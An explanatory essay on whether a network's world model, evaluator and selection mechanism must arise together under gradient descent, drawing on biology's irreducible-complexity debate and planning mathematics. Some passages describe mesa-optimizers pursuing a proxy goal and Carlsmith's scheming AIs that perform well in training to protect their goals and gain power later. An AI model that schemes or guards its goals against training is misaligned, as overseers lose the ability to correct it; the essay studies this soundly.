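# Must the parts of learned planning arrive together? Modular and entangled planning in neural networks

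## Planning inside a trained network and its three parts

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action based on its predicted consequences. A chess program plans when it plays out several lines on an internal board, judges the final positions and makes the most promising move. For decades programmers wrote such procedures by hand. More recently, researchers have looked for planning in neural networks that nobody designed to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported the first evidence of such planning from a network's internal workings. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. It is not obvious how these corrections could produce a procedure whose parts depend on one another, or whether the parts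 have to be distinct.

### Policies and gradient descent

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from what an agent has observed and done so far, together with its task, to a probability for each action. A policy network is a neural network that computes these probabilities from a description of the situation. The definition does not specify how a policy computes them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, notes that a policy can be a plain lookup table or can involve an explicit search.

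The usual way to train such a network is gradient descent. A loss function condenses the network's performance on a batch of examples into one number, the error. For every weight, the training program works out a slope, which is the rate at which the error would rise if that weight alone grew a little. It then moves each weight a short distance against its slope:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is the slope for the weight w, and η (the learning rate) is a small positive number. With η = 0.01, a weight whose slope is 2 goes down by 0.02, and a weight whose slope is −0.5 goes up by 0.005. Computing all the slopes takes only one forward pass and one backward pass through the network, and the backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward one, according to the *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

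The method is local because the slopes describe only the area immediately around the current weights. A very different setting of the weights might do far better, but it has no influence on the next step. The method is also first-order, meaning that it uses slopes and ignores curvature, so it takes no account of how changing one weight would alter the usefulness of changing another. Each slope is calculated as if all the other weights stayed fixed, yet every step moves all the weights at once. The steps are kept small because this mismatch is then harmless.

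### Training without a world model

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, its environment returns a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the agent's weights to increase the expected total reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the methods by what the agent learns. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the next state and the reward from the present state and an action, then uses those predictions to look ahead or to work out a policy. In model-free reinforcement learning, the agent does not learn these predictions. A policy-gradient method, for example, makes an action more probable when more reward than usual followed it.

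Many model-free systems have a second output that estimates the value of the present situation, meaning the total reward still to come. Training ordinarily uses this estimate as a baseline to compare with the reward that actually arrived, which makes learning steadier. The policy output picks the action, and nothing in the design uses the value estimate to compare possible futures, so the value output should not be mistaken for half a planner.

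In model-free training, nobody builds a world model into the network. Some researchers deliberately leave out a planning procedure as well. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes a network that has a memory and runs several rounds of computation before each move, and its designers relied on ordinary model-free training to produce the planning. The label "model-free" describes only the training, so the network may still learn a world model. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined a network of this design that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and found that it had learned part of a world model, in the form of weights that encode how each possible move changes a position.

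The term "world model" is used loosely. Zhu's list of things called world models includes video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. For planning, the useful sense is the narrow one, in which a world model is whatever in a network predicts what an action will lead to.

### One step of lookahead

The smallest complete planner looks one step ahead. Write s for the present situation and a for an action. The planner's rule is

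chosen action = the a that maximises V(f(s, a))

The function f is the world model, which takes the situation and an action and returns a predicted outcome. V is the evaluator, which scores that outcome. The maximisation is the selection mechanism, which chooses the action whose predicted outcome scores highest.

Take a delivery cart at a junction in a warehouse, carrying a parcel for bay 7. It can go left, straight on or right. Let V be the estimated chance of delivering the parcel on time, with invented numbers:

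| Action a | Predicted outcome f(s, a) | Score V |
|---|---|---|
| Left | In the aisle of bay 7, stuck behind a fallen pallet | 0.2 |
| Straight on | On the longer way round to bay 7, path clear | 0.7 |
| Right | Back at the charging station | 0.1 |

The world model supplies the middle column, and the evaluator supplies the last one. The selection mechanism compares 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and returns "straight on".

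Control engineers use a slightly fuller version. The rule in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) minimises the immediate cost of an action plus the discounted estimated cost of everything after it. It minimises rather than maximises only because control engineers count costs where reinforcement learning counts rewards, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes. The shorter formula omits the immediate term, which makes no difference in a game whose only reward is the final result.

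A planner can also apply f repeatedly to look further ahead. With three actions at every step, there are 9 sequences of two moves and 59,049 sequences of ten, so practical programs examine only the promising ones. They score where each sequence ends, carry out the first action of the best one, then discard the rest and plan again from the new situation. Deeper search makes up for a poor evaluator. In the survey's analysis, each further level of search multiplies the evaluator's error by the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step it is delayed. If that factor is 0.9 and the world model is accurate, ten levels cut the error to about 35 per cent of its original size. All of this, including the cart's table as the smallest case, is explicit search, in which the program generates several candidate plans, scores their predicted outcomes and acts on the best.

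*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a DeepMind program whose architecture keeps the parts of planning separate. One learned function predicts the next internal state and the reward, another computes a value and suggests moves, and a hand-written tree search compares the options. The designers still trained the learned functions jointly.

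### The same action from a heuristic

A cart can also go straight on without any of this. If it met the junction thousands of times in training, nearly always with the left aisle blocked, it may have learned the rule "at this junction, with a parcel for bay 7, go straight on". This is a heuristic, a learned rule that maps a situation to an action or a score without comparing predicted outcomes. The table no longer has a middle column, but the action is the same.

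The planner and the heuristic respond differently when something changes. If a worker removes the pallet and the cart's camera detects this, the planner's world model predicts a clear run to the left, the score for that option rises to, say, 0.9, and the cart turns left with no further training. The heuristic still yields "straight on". If the battery is low and the operator replaces the evaluator with one that scores closeness to the charging station, the predictions stay the same, but the cart turns right. According to Murphy, the main advantage of planning at the moment of decision is that a world model learned without any rewards can later be used with any reward function. The disadvantage is that planning is slower, since the planner has to recalculate at every junction.

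Heuristics need not be crude, though. Training could produce the rule "go left if the aisle is clear, otherwise straight on", and the cart would then match the planner on the pallet too. A heuristic can even produce a score for every action. The method known as Q-learning trains a function Q(s, a) that goes directly from a situation and an action to an expected total reward, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. The last step looks just like the planner's selection mechanism, but no predicted outcome has to stand between the action and its score. (Whether a given network has really done without prediction, or has folded it into the same weights as the evaluation, is a separate matter and a harder one.)

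AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, could choose moves with or without search. According to Bertsekas, its trained network could produce a move instantly in any position but was too inaccurate to use on its own. In actual play, the program searched many moves ahead, guided by the network. Bertsekas reports the prevailing belief that long lookahead contributed more to the success of such chess programs than the trained evaluator did. In chess, then, good planning was stronger than good heuristics, so training could improve a network's play by moving it from heuristics to planning.

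### When the trained network is itself an optimizer

The best-known definition of internal planning comes from AI safety research. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function, and if that function is "explicitly represented within the system". Good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it doesn't qualify, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap runs no search itself.

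Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through settings of the weights. If the trained network also runs a search, there are two optimizers. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls gradient descent the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" to mean one level below. The mesa-objective is the objective that the network's search uses, and it corresponds to V in the planner's formula. The search corresponds to the maximisation, along with whatever generates the options. A world model is involved when the options are actions or plans, because their merit depends on what they lead to.

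Bush and colleagues use a looser definition. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The agent can make these predictions by any method, and the network does not have to represent an objective explicitly. A network could therefore meet their definition but remain a doubtful case under the 2019 one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

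Their maze example shows why it matters whether a network searches. An agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training happens to be red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn identical rewards, so training gives no reason to prefer one over the other. In a new maze, the doors are blue and a few other objects are red. If the agent's search scores outcomes by redness, it will use all the skill it acquired in training to reach the red objects instead of the intended doors. A collection of heuristics can also fail in a new maze, but its failures need not amount to competently pursuing any goal.

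Tests of behaviour during training cannot rule this out. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said that a model with an internal objective and a model with a bag of heuristics may act identically on all the training data and still differ afterwards. Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, consisted mostly of heuristics and did little searching, even though it played as if winning were its goal. It is less certain how far the danger depends on search in particular. The 2019 paper assumes that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but adds in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

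Hubinger and colleagues also give a reason to expect that training will sometimes favour search. For tic-tac-toe a few fixed rules give perfect play, so a search would add nothing. Matters change when a task comes in many versions that each need a different policy. In their toy model, training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Building a network that can itself contribute x bits of search to each version costs c(x) of that budget, and the remainder has to be spread over all N versions. Each version then receives

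(P − c(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Say P is 1,000, and a search worth 10 bits costs 500 to build. With 10 versions, pure heuristics get 100 bits each, while the searching network gets 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 versions the heuristics get 10 bits each and the searching network 5 + 10 = 15. The balance tips at 50 versions, because the cost of building the search is paid once and its benefit comes back in every version.

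The toy model compares finished networks. It includes a penalty for search but assumes that training can produce a network that searches. Gradient descent can only take small steps from the current weights, each in a direction that lowers the current error. This raises the question of whether small improvements, each useful on its own, can lead from heuristics to search. According to one argument, they cannot, because a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism are useless until all three are in place.

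## The argument that the parts must arrive together

A world model alone would tell the delivery cart what lies down each aisle but give it no reason to prefer one. An evaluator alone could score only the junction where the cart already stands, and a selection mechanism alone would have no scores to compare. The irreducibility argument starts from this mutual dependence and runs as follows:

1. A world model, an evaluator or a selection mechanism brings no gain unless the other two are present.
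2. Training keeps only changes that bring a gain.
3. The three parts are distinct components, and each is either present or absent.
4. So no series of gains leads from a network with none of the parts to a network with all of them.

This numbered version is a reconstruction, because the closest published statements are less precise and do not name all three parts. Its premises are, in order, the uselessness premise, the gains-only premise and the separability premise.

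The reasoning is valid. Three parts that are each present or absent allow eight kinds of network: one with none of the parts, one with all three, and six with one or two. Under the uselessness premise, those six perform no better than the network with none. The list does not state that a small correction cannot install two parts at once, but this is a safe assumption. Every route to the full planner therefore begins by adding a single part, which training does not keep.

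The count of eight depends on the separability premise. If a network can have a weak world model, or if the same weights can do some predicting and some judging, then the list of eight omits most possible networks, and the argument has not shown that those networks are useless.

A part that does nothing for planning might still bring a gain by lowering the error in some other way. To rule out the parts being learned one at a time, the uselessness premise has to mean that a lone part does not lower the error at all. That is a much stronger claim than that a lone part cannot plan.

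### Published versions of the worry

The closest published statement of this argument is a short passage on reachability by Hubinger and colleagues. They observe that almost every training method in use is a local search, so it can miss an excellent algorithm if all similar algorithms perform badly. An algorithm is reachable if performance rises more or less steadily along some path to it. They suspect that search algorithms are hard to reach, because much of the algorithm may have to be in place before performance improves at all. How hard they are to reach depends on whether the training method can get across small dips and flat stretches in performance.

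They leave open the possibility that training can produce a planner, and they list conditions that would make this easier. A larger network can represent more algorithms, so training may have more ways to reach a planner. A memory lets a network store intermediate results and spread a long computation over several steps. Designers can also write the search procedure by hand and have the network learn only the objective. MuZero's tree search was written by hand, so training did not have to produce a selection mechanism.

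Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes a similar barrier to removing the time limit from a network's goal. A schemer, in this report's sense, is an AI that performs well in training as a means of gaining power later. Suppose a network already plans, understands how its training works, and cares about collecting gold coins before the current training episode ends. If it cared about gold coins over all time, it might aim for high reward now so that training would leave its goal alone and it could collect more coins later. That would raise its training score, so one might expect gradient descent to remove the time limit.

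The chapter *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* questions whether gradient descent could do so. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form, which estimates the slopes from a random batch of examples.) The slopes reflect only the effects of tiny changes to the weights. A network that cares about coins for slightly longer may not scheme at all, and then the tiny change brings no benefit. Dropping the time limit altogether might bring one, but that may not be a tiny change. Carlsmith compares it to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with family into a person devoted to the far future by making one very small adjustment to the strengths of the connections in the brain.

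This barrier separates two goals of a network that can already plan. The network has all three parts from the start, and only what the evaluator rates highly has to change. Carlsmith's doubt could therefore be sound even if planners form easily. The two worries overlap if training also has to build new machinery for the reasoning that scheming requires, which the chapter says would make the change even harder.

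Carlsmith considers the barrier a relatively strong objection to this particular story about scheming, but not a decisive one. A network has an enormous number of weights, and people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can reach in a space with so many dimensions. Carlsmith cites the claim that eyes cannot evolve as an example of such an intuition going wrong.

### Taking a planner apart and putting one together

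Ablation experiments, in which researchers disable parts of a trained network, can show which parts the network needs, but not whether those parts arrived together. Suppose a researcher finds a network that plans, and its play collapses when she disables any one of its world model, evaluator and selection mechanism. The finished network needs all three parts, but it may not have needed all of them at every earlier stage.

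The cart can serve as a counterexample, again with invented numbers:

| Stage | What the network does at the junction | Parcels on time, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows the heuristic "go straight on" | 60 |
| 2 | Also predicts what lies down each aisle; the heuristic now says "left if clear, otherwise straight on" | 70 |
| 3 | Also estimates its chance of arriving on time, and speeds up when the chance is low | 75 |
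| 4 | Also applies that estimate to the predicted outcomes and compares them; the heuristic decides close cases | 85 |
| 5 | Has lost the heuristic; the comparison decides every case | 88 |

At stage 5, removing any of the three parts makes the cart choose exits at random. Yet the cart did better at every stage than at the one before. The world model was first useful for informing a heuristic, and the evaluator for setting the speed. The table proves only that such a history is possible. The stages are also large, and gradient descent would need the error to slope downward within each stage as well as between stages.

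Ablation does provide some evidence about how the network developed. If losing any single part is fatal, the last step cannot have been simply adding one part to others already in their present form, because the network just before that step would have been useless. In the table, the last step was the loss of a heuristic that had been compensating for the missing parts. Alternatively, the parts might have changed gradually until none could work without the rest.

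### Irreducible complexity in biology

Biologists have been answering arguments of this form since Darwin's time. The University of Utah's *Irreducible Complexity* recounts an early one, made by Charles Pritchard in 1866. Pritchard argued that changing one surface of the eye's lens would not improve the eye unless the other surface and the cornea changed at the same time and by exactly the right amount. Biologists can now describe a series of small steps from a simple eyespot to an eye with a lens, each useful to the animal that had it, and molecular evidence supports the view that eyes evolved by natural selection.

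The modern version comes from the biochemist Michael Behe. *Darwin's Black Box* (1996) calls a system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched, interacting parts and effectively stops working when any one of them is removed. Behe's example is a mousetrap, which cannot catch mice without its spring. The biologist Kenneth Miller, in *Ken Miller's Guest Post, Part Two*, points out that calling a system irreducibly complex amounts to claiming that it cannot have evolved, because its parts supposedly do nothing until they combine. Behe went on to argue that such systems must have had an intelligent designer. Biologists and philosophers reject that conclusion, and several of their replies apply to any argument of this form.

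*Irreducible incoherence and Intelligent Design* distinguishes a weak reading of irreducible complexity from a strong one. On the weak reading, a system that loses a part can no longer perform its present function. Experiments can establish this, and evolution can produce such systems. On the strong reading, a system that lacks a part has no function of any kind, in any setting. Only the strong kind would be an obstacle to evolution, and the paper expresses doubt that Behe could ever demonstrate it. It argues that Behe defines irreducible complexity in the weak sense but draws conclusions that require the strong one.

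Behe conceded part of the point in *Reply to my critics* (2001), where he admitted that the definition is about removing parts from a working system, whereas evolution has to bring the parts together. A lawyer read the passage aloud in 2005 at the trial over the teaching of intelligent design in Dover, Pennsylvania. According to the transcript in the Talk.Origins Archive, Behe confirmed that he had promised to repair this "defect" and said it had not seemed serious enough to repair yet.

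A later definition of Behe's, quoted by Rusbult, an author more sympathetic to design arguments, does concern history. Under this definition, an evolutionary pathway is irreducibly complex if it contains necessary mutations that selection did not favour, and the number of these is its degree of irreducible complexity. Whether a pathway contains such mutations is a better question to ask, but answering it requires knowing the pathway, and taking the finished system apart is not enough.

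### How parts become indispensable

In 1918, long before Behe, the geneticist Hermann Muller explained how evolution produces parts that cannot function without one another. *Irreducible incoherence and Intelligent Design* reports Muller's observation that many features were "originally merely an asset" and became necessary only when other features changed to depend on them. A new part slightly improves a system that already works. The older parts then adapt to it, and eventually the organism cannot survive without it. On this account, we should expect a system that evolved gradually to have mutually dependent parts.

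Parts can also first serve other functions. The small bones of the mammalian middle ear came from the rear of the reptilian jaw, where they were fully functional before they had any role in hearing. *Irreducible Complexity Demystified* (Dunkelberg, 2003) gives a much more recent case. Pentachlorophenol, a toxic wood preservative used since the 1930s, is not known to occur in nature. One soil bacterium needs three enzymes, acting in succession, to feed on it. The bacterium already used two of them on milder, naturally occurring compounds. The third had a different role in its metabolism, and a recent mutation apparently made the cell produce it all the time. All three enzymes therefore existed before the function that requires them.

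Other systems become irreducible by losing parts. A stone arch falls if any stone is missing, so builders hold it up with scaffolding until the last stone is in. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested that the interlocking chemistry of living cells had similar supports, which later disappeared. Biological systems often contain spare capacity that could play this role, and a system that loses it may become irreducible. *Of Mousetraps and Men* (National Center for Science Education, 2000) describes mice bred without the gene p53, which helps control cell division and DNA repair. They develop tumours early but are viable and fertile, apparently because other proteins make up for the loss.

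Unlike these replies, Dunkelberg questions the division into parts. If we divide a leg into three major pieces, losing any one of them ends walking, so the leg is irreducibly complex. If we count every bone as a part, the leg is no longer irreducibly complex, because an animal can walk without a toe. Organisms do not come already divided into parts, and whether a system is irreducibly complex depends on how we divide it. William Dembski, an ally of Behe, tried to solve this problem in 2002 with a revised definition that requires the parts to be "nonarbitrarily individuated", meaning that the division must not depend on the observer's choice. The phrase does not supply a way to find such a division.

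Dunkelberg also argues that Behe's reason does not support his conclusion. Behe concludes that slight modifications cannot produce the system because it does not work when a whole part is removed. But removing a whole part is not a slight modification, and a precursor may have had every part in a less specialised form. The Venus flytrap, for example, needs its two lobes, the hinge between them, its trigger hairs and its spines. It very likely descends from plants like the sundews, which catch insects on sticky leaves that slowly curl around them. The leaf gradually changed into a snapping trap and the plant lost the glue, with no stage at which an incomplete trap lacked a hinge.

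### Fifty populations of digital organisms

The evolutionary path to a complex feature is mostly lost in living things, but software can keep a complete record of it. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used this advantage to study digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves with occasional random errors and compete for processing time. Each population started as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor that could only copy itself. Organisms could earn extra processing time by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU (for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, and a single wrong bit meant no reward. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write took 19 instructions.

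EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The EQU-only populations failed even though they tried more variants on average (about 21.5 million against 12.2 million). No single simpler function was essential. Of 360 more populations in which one or two of the simpler functions earned no reward, 124 still evolved EQU.

They then examined the first organism to perform EQU in one of the populations. Disabling any one of 35 of its 60 instructions destroyed the function, so it was irreducibly complex by Behe's original test. Yet it had evolved gradually, and its history was fully documented. It differed from its parent by a single mutation, and 22 of the 35 instructions also served simpler functions that the organism could perform. Mutation had produced 27 of the 35, and 26 of those had appeared before any ancestor could perform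 EQU.

The study also shows that ablation can undercount the parts involved in a function. In an organism from another population, only 17 instructions seemed necessary for EQU, fewer than in the researchers' own program. The organism turned out to contain some redundancy, so disabling instructions one at a time missed some of those it used for EQU.

Progress towards EQU was uneven. In the population studied most closely, the line of descent to EQU had 111 steps, of which 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU knocked out a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first organism with EQU, the organism lost EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful one step earlier.

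Dembski objected that the simulation assumes what it sets out to show, because the programmers chose to reward the simpler functions. *Evolving Complex Stuff*, an article on the blog The Panda's Thumb, answers that the experiment set up the conditions that evolutionary theory describes and compared them with a control. That answer is enough to rebut the claim that irreducibly complex systems can never evolve, but Dembski's objection still has some force when the result is extended from digital organisms to neural networks. The 50 populations failed when only the final function was rewarded, and whether a network faces the same condition depends on what its training rewards. If the uselessness premise were true of planning, a network learning to plan would be in the position of those 50 populations.

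### What survives the move to gradient descent

The harmful and neutral steps in these experiments are evidence against the gains-only premise, at least for evolution, but they lend little support to the idea that gradient descent could take such steps too. A population of 3,600 can include a few unfit members while most of the others are unaffected, and each random mutation is actually tried before selection acts on the result. A training run usually adjusts one set of weights and never tries a distant setting. Estimating the slopes from random batches adds some noise, so a step can occasionally make the network worse overall, but this is a much weaker way to get past changes that bring no improvement. The gains-only premise is therefore closer to the truth for gradient descent than for evolution.

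Hubinger and colleagues mention another reason evolution might be more likely than gradient descent to produce planners. Evolution selects DNA, which shapes a brain only indirectly, and this creates pressure towards compact brains. A search procedure can compactly replace a long list of specific responses. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it lacks that particular pressure.

Gradient descent has a large advantage that bears on Pritchard's objection about the eye. It moves all the weights together, so a change involving a thousand of them does not require a thousand lucky accidents to coincide. This helps only if the slopes are not zero. Each slope is calculated with the other weights held fixed, so if the parts are completely useless without one another, the slopes are zero and the weights that would build those parts do not move. If each part is already slightly useful, they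 can all grow together.

The replies that deny the uselessness premise carry over well, because they don't depend on where new variants come from. Muller's assets, the ear bones and the scaffolding require only that an intermediate stage be useful. In a network, a prediction can be useful by improving a heuristic, as in the cart's table. An evaluator may not even need an early use. The value output of a model-free system can become accurate before anything uses it to compare options, because training corrects it against actual rewards. Scaffolding also has a plausible counterpart, because many training methods penalize large weights, which tends to shrink a heuristic that no longer contributes. Gene duplication, a common source of new parts in biology, has no direct equivalent, since gradient descent does not copy components, but a large network starts with many spare units that training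 can use.

These replies still assume a list of three parts and look for a separate benefit for each. A defender of the irreducibility argument can ask what the benefit is in every new case, and it is not easy to name one for the selection mechanism. Dunkelberg's points about the leg and the flytrap go further because they are objections to the separability premise. That premise combines two claims, that the parts are distinct and that each is either wholly present or wholly absent.

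Digital organisms fit the all-or-nothing claim far better than neural networks do. An instruction is either in the program or not, and an organism that gets 31 of 32 bits right receives no reward for EQU, yet EQU still evolved. In a neural network, a weight can change from 0.01 to 0.02, and the output usually changes only a little. The network's predictions can be slightly better than guesses, and its preference for one action over another can be slight, so gradient descent does not require a world model to be either complete or absent.

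The claim that the parts are distinct is harder to judge, and more of the argument depends on it. Parts that develop gradually can still be separate, and if they are, each may improve little until the others become useful. If the same weights both predict and evaluate, one small correction can improve both abilities at once, and the network may never have had one without the other. Whether a network can work this way depends on what it computes between its input and its choice of action.

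## How the same weights can predict and evaluate

When the operator gave the delivery cart a new evaluator, the cart's predictions stayed the same because f and V are separate functions in the planner's rule. A trained network consists only of weights and activations, the numbers its units compute for a particular input. Gradient descent can lower the error whether or not predictions and scores come from different parts of the network.

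### A test for entanglement

In a modular implementation of planning, a researcher can locate each part and change it without changing the others. In an entangled implementation, the same weights or activations do the work of two or more parts. A network can lie anywhere between these two extremes.

To place a network on the scale from modular to entangled, a researcher can pick one of its predictions, such as that the left aisle is blocked, and look for an intervention that reverses it. The score for turning left should go up because the predicted outcome is now better, but she checks that the rule that turns outcomes into scores has stayed the same. She also does the reverse, changing which outcomes score highly and checking whether the predictions change. The more one part shifts when she changes the other, the more entangled they are.

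She has to decide beforehand which interventions count, because with enough retraining almost any network could acquire new predictions and keep its old scores. She could reasonably allow overwriting some activations or changing a small set of weights, with no further training. Success would show that the parts are separable, but failure may only mean that she looked in the wrong place. In *Searching for Search*, the alignment researchers NicholasKees and janus (2022) doubt that anyone could make a chess network treat the king as safe without disturbing many related judgements, or make a network compute 2 + 2 = 5 without ruining its arithmetic.

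Parts can share weights without sharing activations. If a network runs the same layer twice, first to predict where a move leads and then to score the result, changing the layer's weights disturbs both jobs. But a researcher can overwrite the prediction between the two runs without changing how the layer scores it. Parts can also have separate weights but share an activation. If one set of weights estimates how likely the cart is to reach a bay, another estimates how good it would be to arrive there, and the network keeps only the product, then overwriting that product changes the forecast and the score together.

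A part can also be spread over many layers without being entangled. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes information through its layers in one direction, so no layer can feed its output back into itself. *Searching for Search* points out that if the network needs an evaluator at ten points in the computation, training has to build ten copies. If changing all ten copies in the same way left every prediction intact, the evaluator would be modular even though it was spread across the network.

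### What alignment researchers expected to find

Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023), in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, argue that today's common architectures, such as transformers and convolutional networks, are unlikely to contain a distinct optimizer module. They compare such a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster searches very little and relies on heuristics shaped by years of searching.

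Their main reason is that a network has limited capacity. A network that passes information through n layers once can carry out at most about n steps of a repeated procedure, and each step needs its own copy of the circuitry. They think a stack of heuristics, each doing part of what a search would do, makes better use of the same layers. They therefore expect more capable models to do more internal optimization, with no cut-off point between none and full, although behaviour could still change sharply at some point.

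*Clarifying mesa-optimization* also makes testable predictions. One is that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will not rediscover the textbook procedures for solving it. A reader replied that a network with enough layers probably would, and one of the authors answered that such a finding would change their view quite a bit. The essay also concedes that its arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence, meaning repeated use of the same weights. The Sokoban network from the beginning of this report is recurrent, so the argument about limited room is much weaker there.

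NicholasKees and janus add that a network could search without ever representing complete moves or plans. Chess masters remember positions as familiar groups of pieces, and their advantage over novices disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Describing positions this way leaves out most possible arrangements, so there is less to search. A player can also search through threats. If the queen is under attack, every good plan has to deal with that, which rules out most moves without the player having to list them. A threat is entangled in the sense used here, because it combines a predicted move with the judgement that the move would be bad. A researcher who looked for a predicted board in one place and a score in another could miss this kind of planning. A later essay, *Searching for Searching for Search*, suggests that looking for search inside networks has such serious conceptual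 problems that it may not be worth pursuing.

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, a section of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith divides a mind differently. A cleanly goal-directed system has a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine", which includes its world model and its reasoning. Gradient descent could rewrite the slot, and the engine would immediately serve the new goal. In a messy system, goal-directed behaviour comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires. Giving it a new goal might mean changing its habits of attention and its rules of thumb throughout. Carlsmith sees this as a spectrum and suspects humans are somewhere in the middle. People can work out how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also reach for a cookie because they walked past the jar. This distinction separates the evaluator from everything else, so a network could be clean in Carlsmith's sense even if its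 world model and selection mechanism were thoroughly entangled.

The arguments in these essays were based on architecture and human analogies, since hardly anyone had yet examined a planning network from the inside. The essays also leave open the more basic question of whether weights that predict and evaluate at the same time can plan at all, but standard planning mathematics shows that they can.

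### Value iteration

Value iteration is a classic planning algorithm that works out the value of every situation at once. It starts from a guess, often zero everywhere, and repeats one update:

new V(s) = the maximum over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this leads to situation s′. The sum runs over all possible next situations, and γ is the discount factor. Every update uses a world model (P), an evaluator (V) and a selection mechanism (taking the maximum).

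Suppose three squares, A, B and C, lie in a row, with a reward of 10 at C, after which the task ends. Let γ be 0.9 and all values start at zero. The first update sets the value of C to 10, the second sets B to 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the third sets A to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Each update predicts one move ahead and passes the value one square back. The value at A therefore reflects a forecast of two moves, although the algorithm never stores the route from A through B to C.

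*Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) builds this update into a neural network. The network produces a map of rewards and runs a convolutional layer over it, with one output map for each action. At every square it keeps the highest value across the actions, then feeds the result back through the same layer. K rounds of this amount to K rounds of value iteration. The layer's weights correspond to the transition probabilities multiplied by the discount factor. A weight of 0.72 could therefore mean a move that succeeds 80 per cent of the time with a discount factor of 0.9, or one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with a discount factor of 0.8, and we cannot tell which from the weight alone.

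Tamar and colleagues trained the network to imitate optimal moves on grid maps with random obstacles, and it handled unfamiliar maps better than ordinary networks did. The rewards and transitions it learns don't have to match the true ones, as long as the resulting plan is useful. In a maze, for instance, the learned transitions can allow every move while the reward map gives squares near obstacles a negative reward. The reward map then holds information about where moves lead, which belongs in the world model. Replacing that map to give the network a new goal would also remove its information about obstacles.

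The designers supplied the loop and the maximum by hand, so we can't tell from the experiment whether training would produce them. But it does show that a planner can work well without separating its knowledge of the world from its preferences.

### The successor representation

Prediction and evaluation merge more completely if the policy is fixed. No choice remains to be made, so the maximum drops out and P becomes a single table, or matrix, of the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one. Write r for the list of rewards and V for the list of values. The value of a situation is its own reward, plus the discounted reward expected after one step, plus the reward after two steps, and so on:

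V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

Every term ends in r, so we can take it outside a bracket:

V = (I + γP + γ²P² + …) r = M r, where M = (I − γP)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. The short form with the inverse is correct because multiplying the long sum by (I − γP) cancels every term except the first. M is the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. Each entry is the expected number of visits to one situation when the agent starts from another, with later visits discounted. As Murphy puts it, M replaces individual transitions with their accumulated effect, just as a value function replaces individual rewards with total future reward.

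For squares A, B and C, with a policy of always moving forward, the row of M for A is 1, 0.9 and 0.81. With a reward of 10 at C, the value of A is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the reward moves to B, the value of A immediately becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9, because only r has changed. If the reward stays at C but a shelf collapses between B and C, the cart can learn at B that B no longer leads to C. This corrects the row for B, but the row for A still contains 0.81, so the cart keeps valuing A at 8.1 until it has made new journeys from A.

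Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated both kinds of change in mazes modelled on Edward Tolman's classic experiments with rodents. An agent that had learned M while wandering at random found the shortest path to a newly placed reward at once. When a barrier closed its usual route, it headed for the barrier anyway. No setting of the learning parameters removed this failure. Their comparison gives three points on the scale between modular and entangled:

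| What the agent stores | A reward changes | A path closes |
|---|---|---|
| P and r | Adjusts at once | Adjusts at once |
| M and r | Adjusts at once | Needs new journeys |
| V only | Needs new journeys | Needs new journeys |

The test for entanglement gives a different result in each direction for the agent in the middle row. Its rewards can change while its predictions stay fixed, a property that *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) calls "modularity". But editing a single entry of M can't correct a single transition, because each transition affects many entries. M also depends on the policy and the discount factor, so after the rewards change, the new values describe the reward the agent would get by following its old policy.

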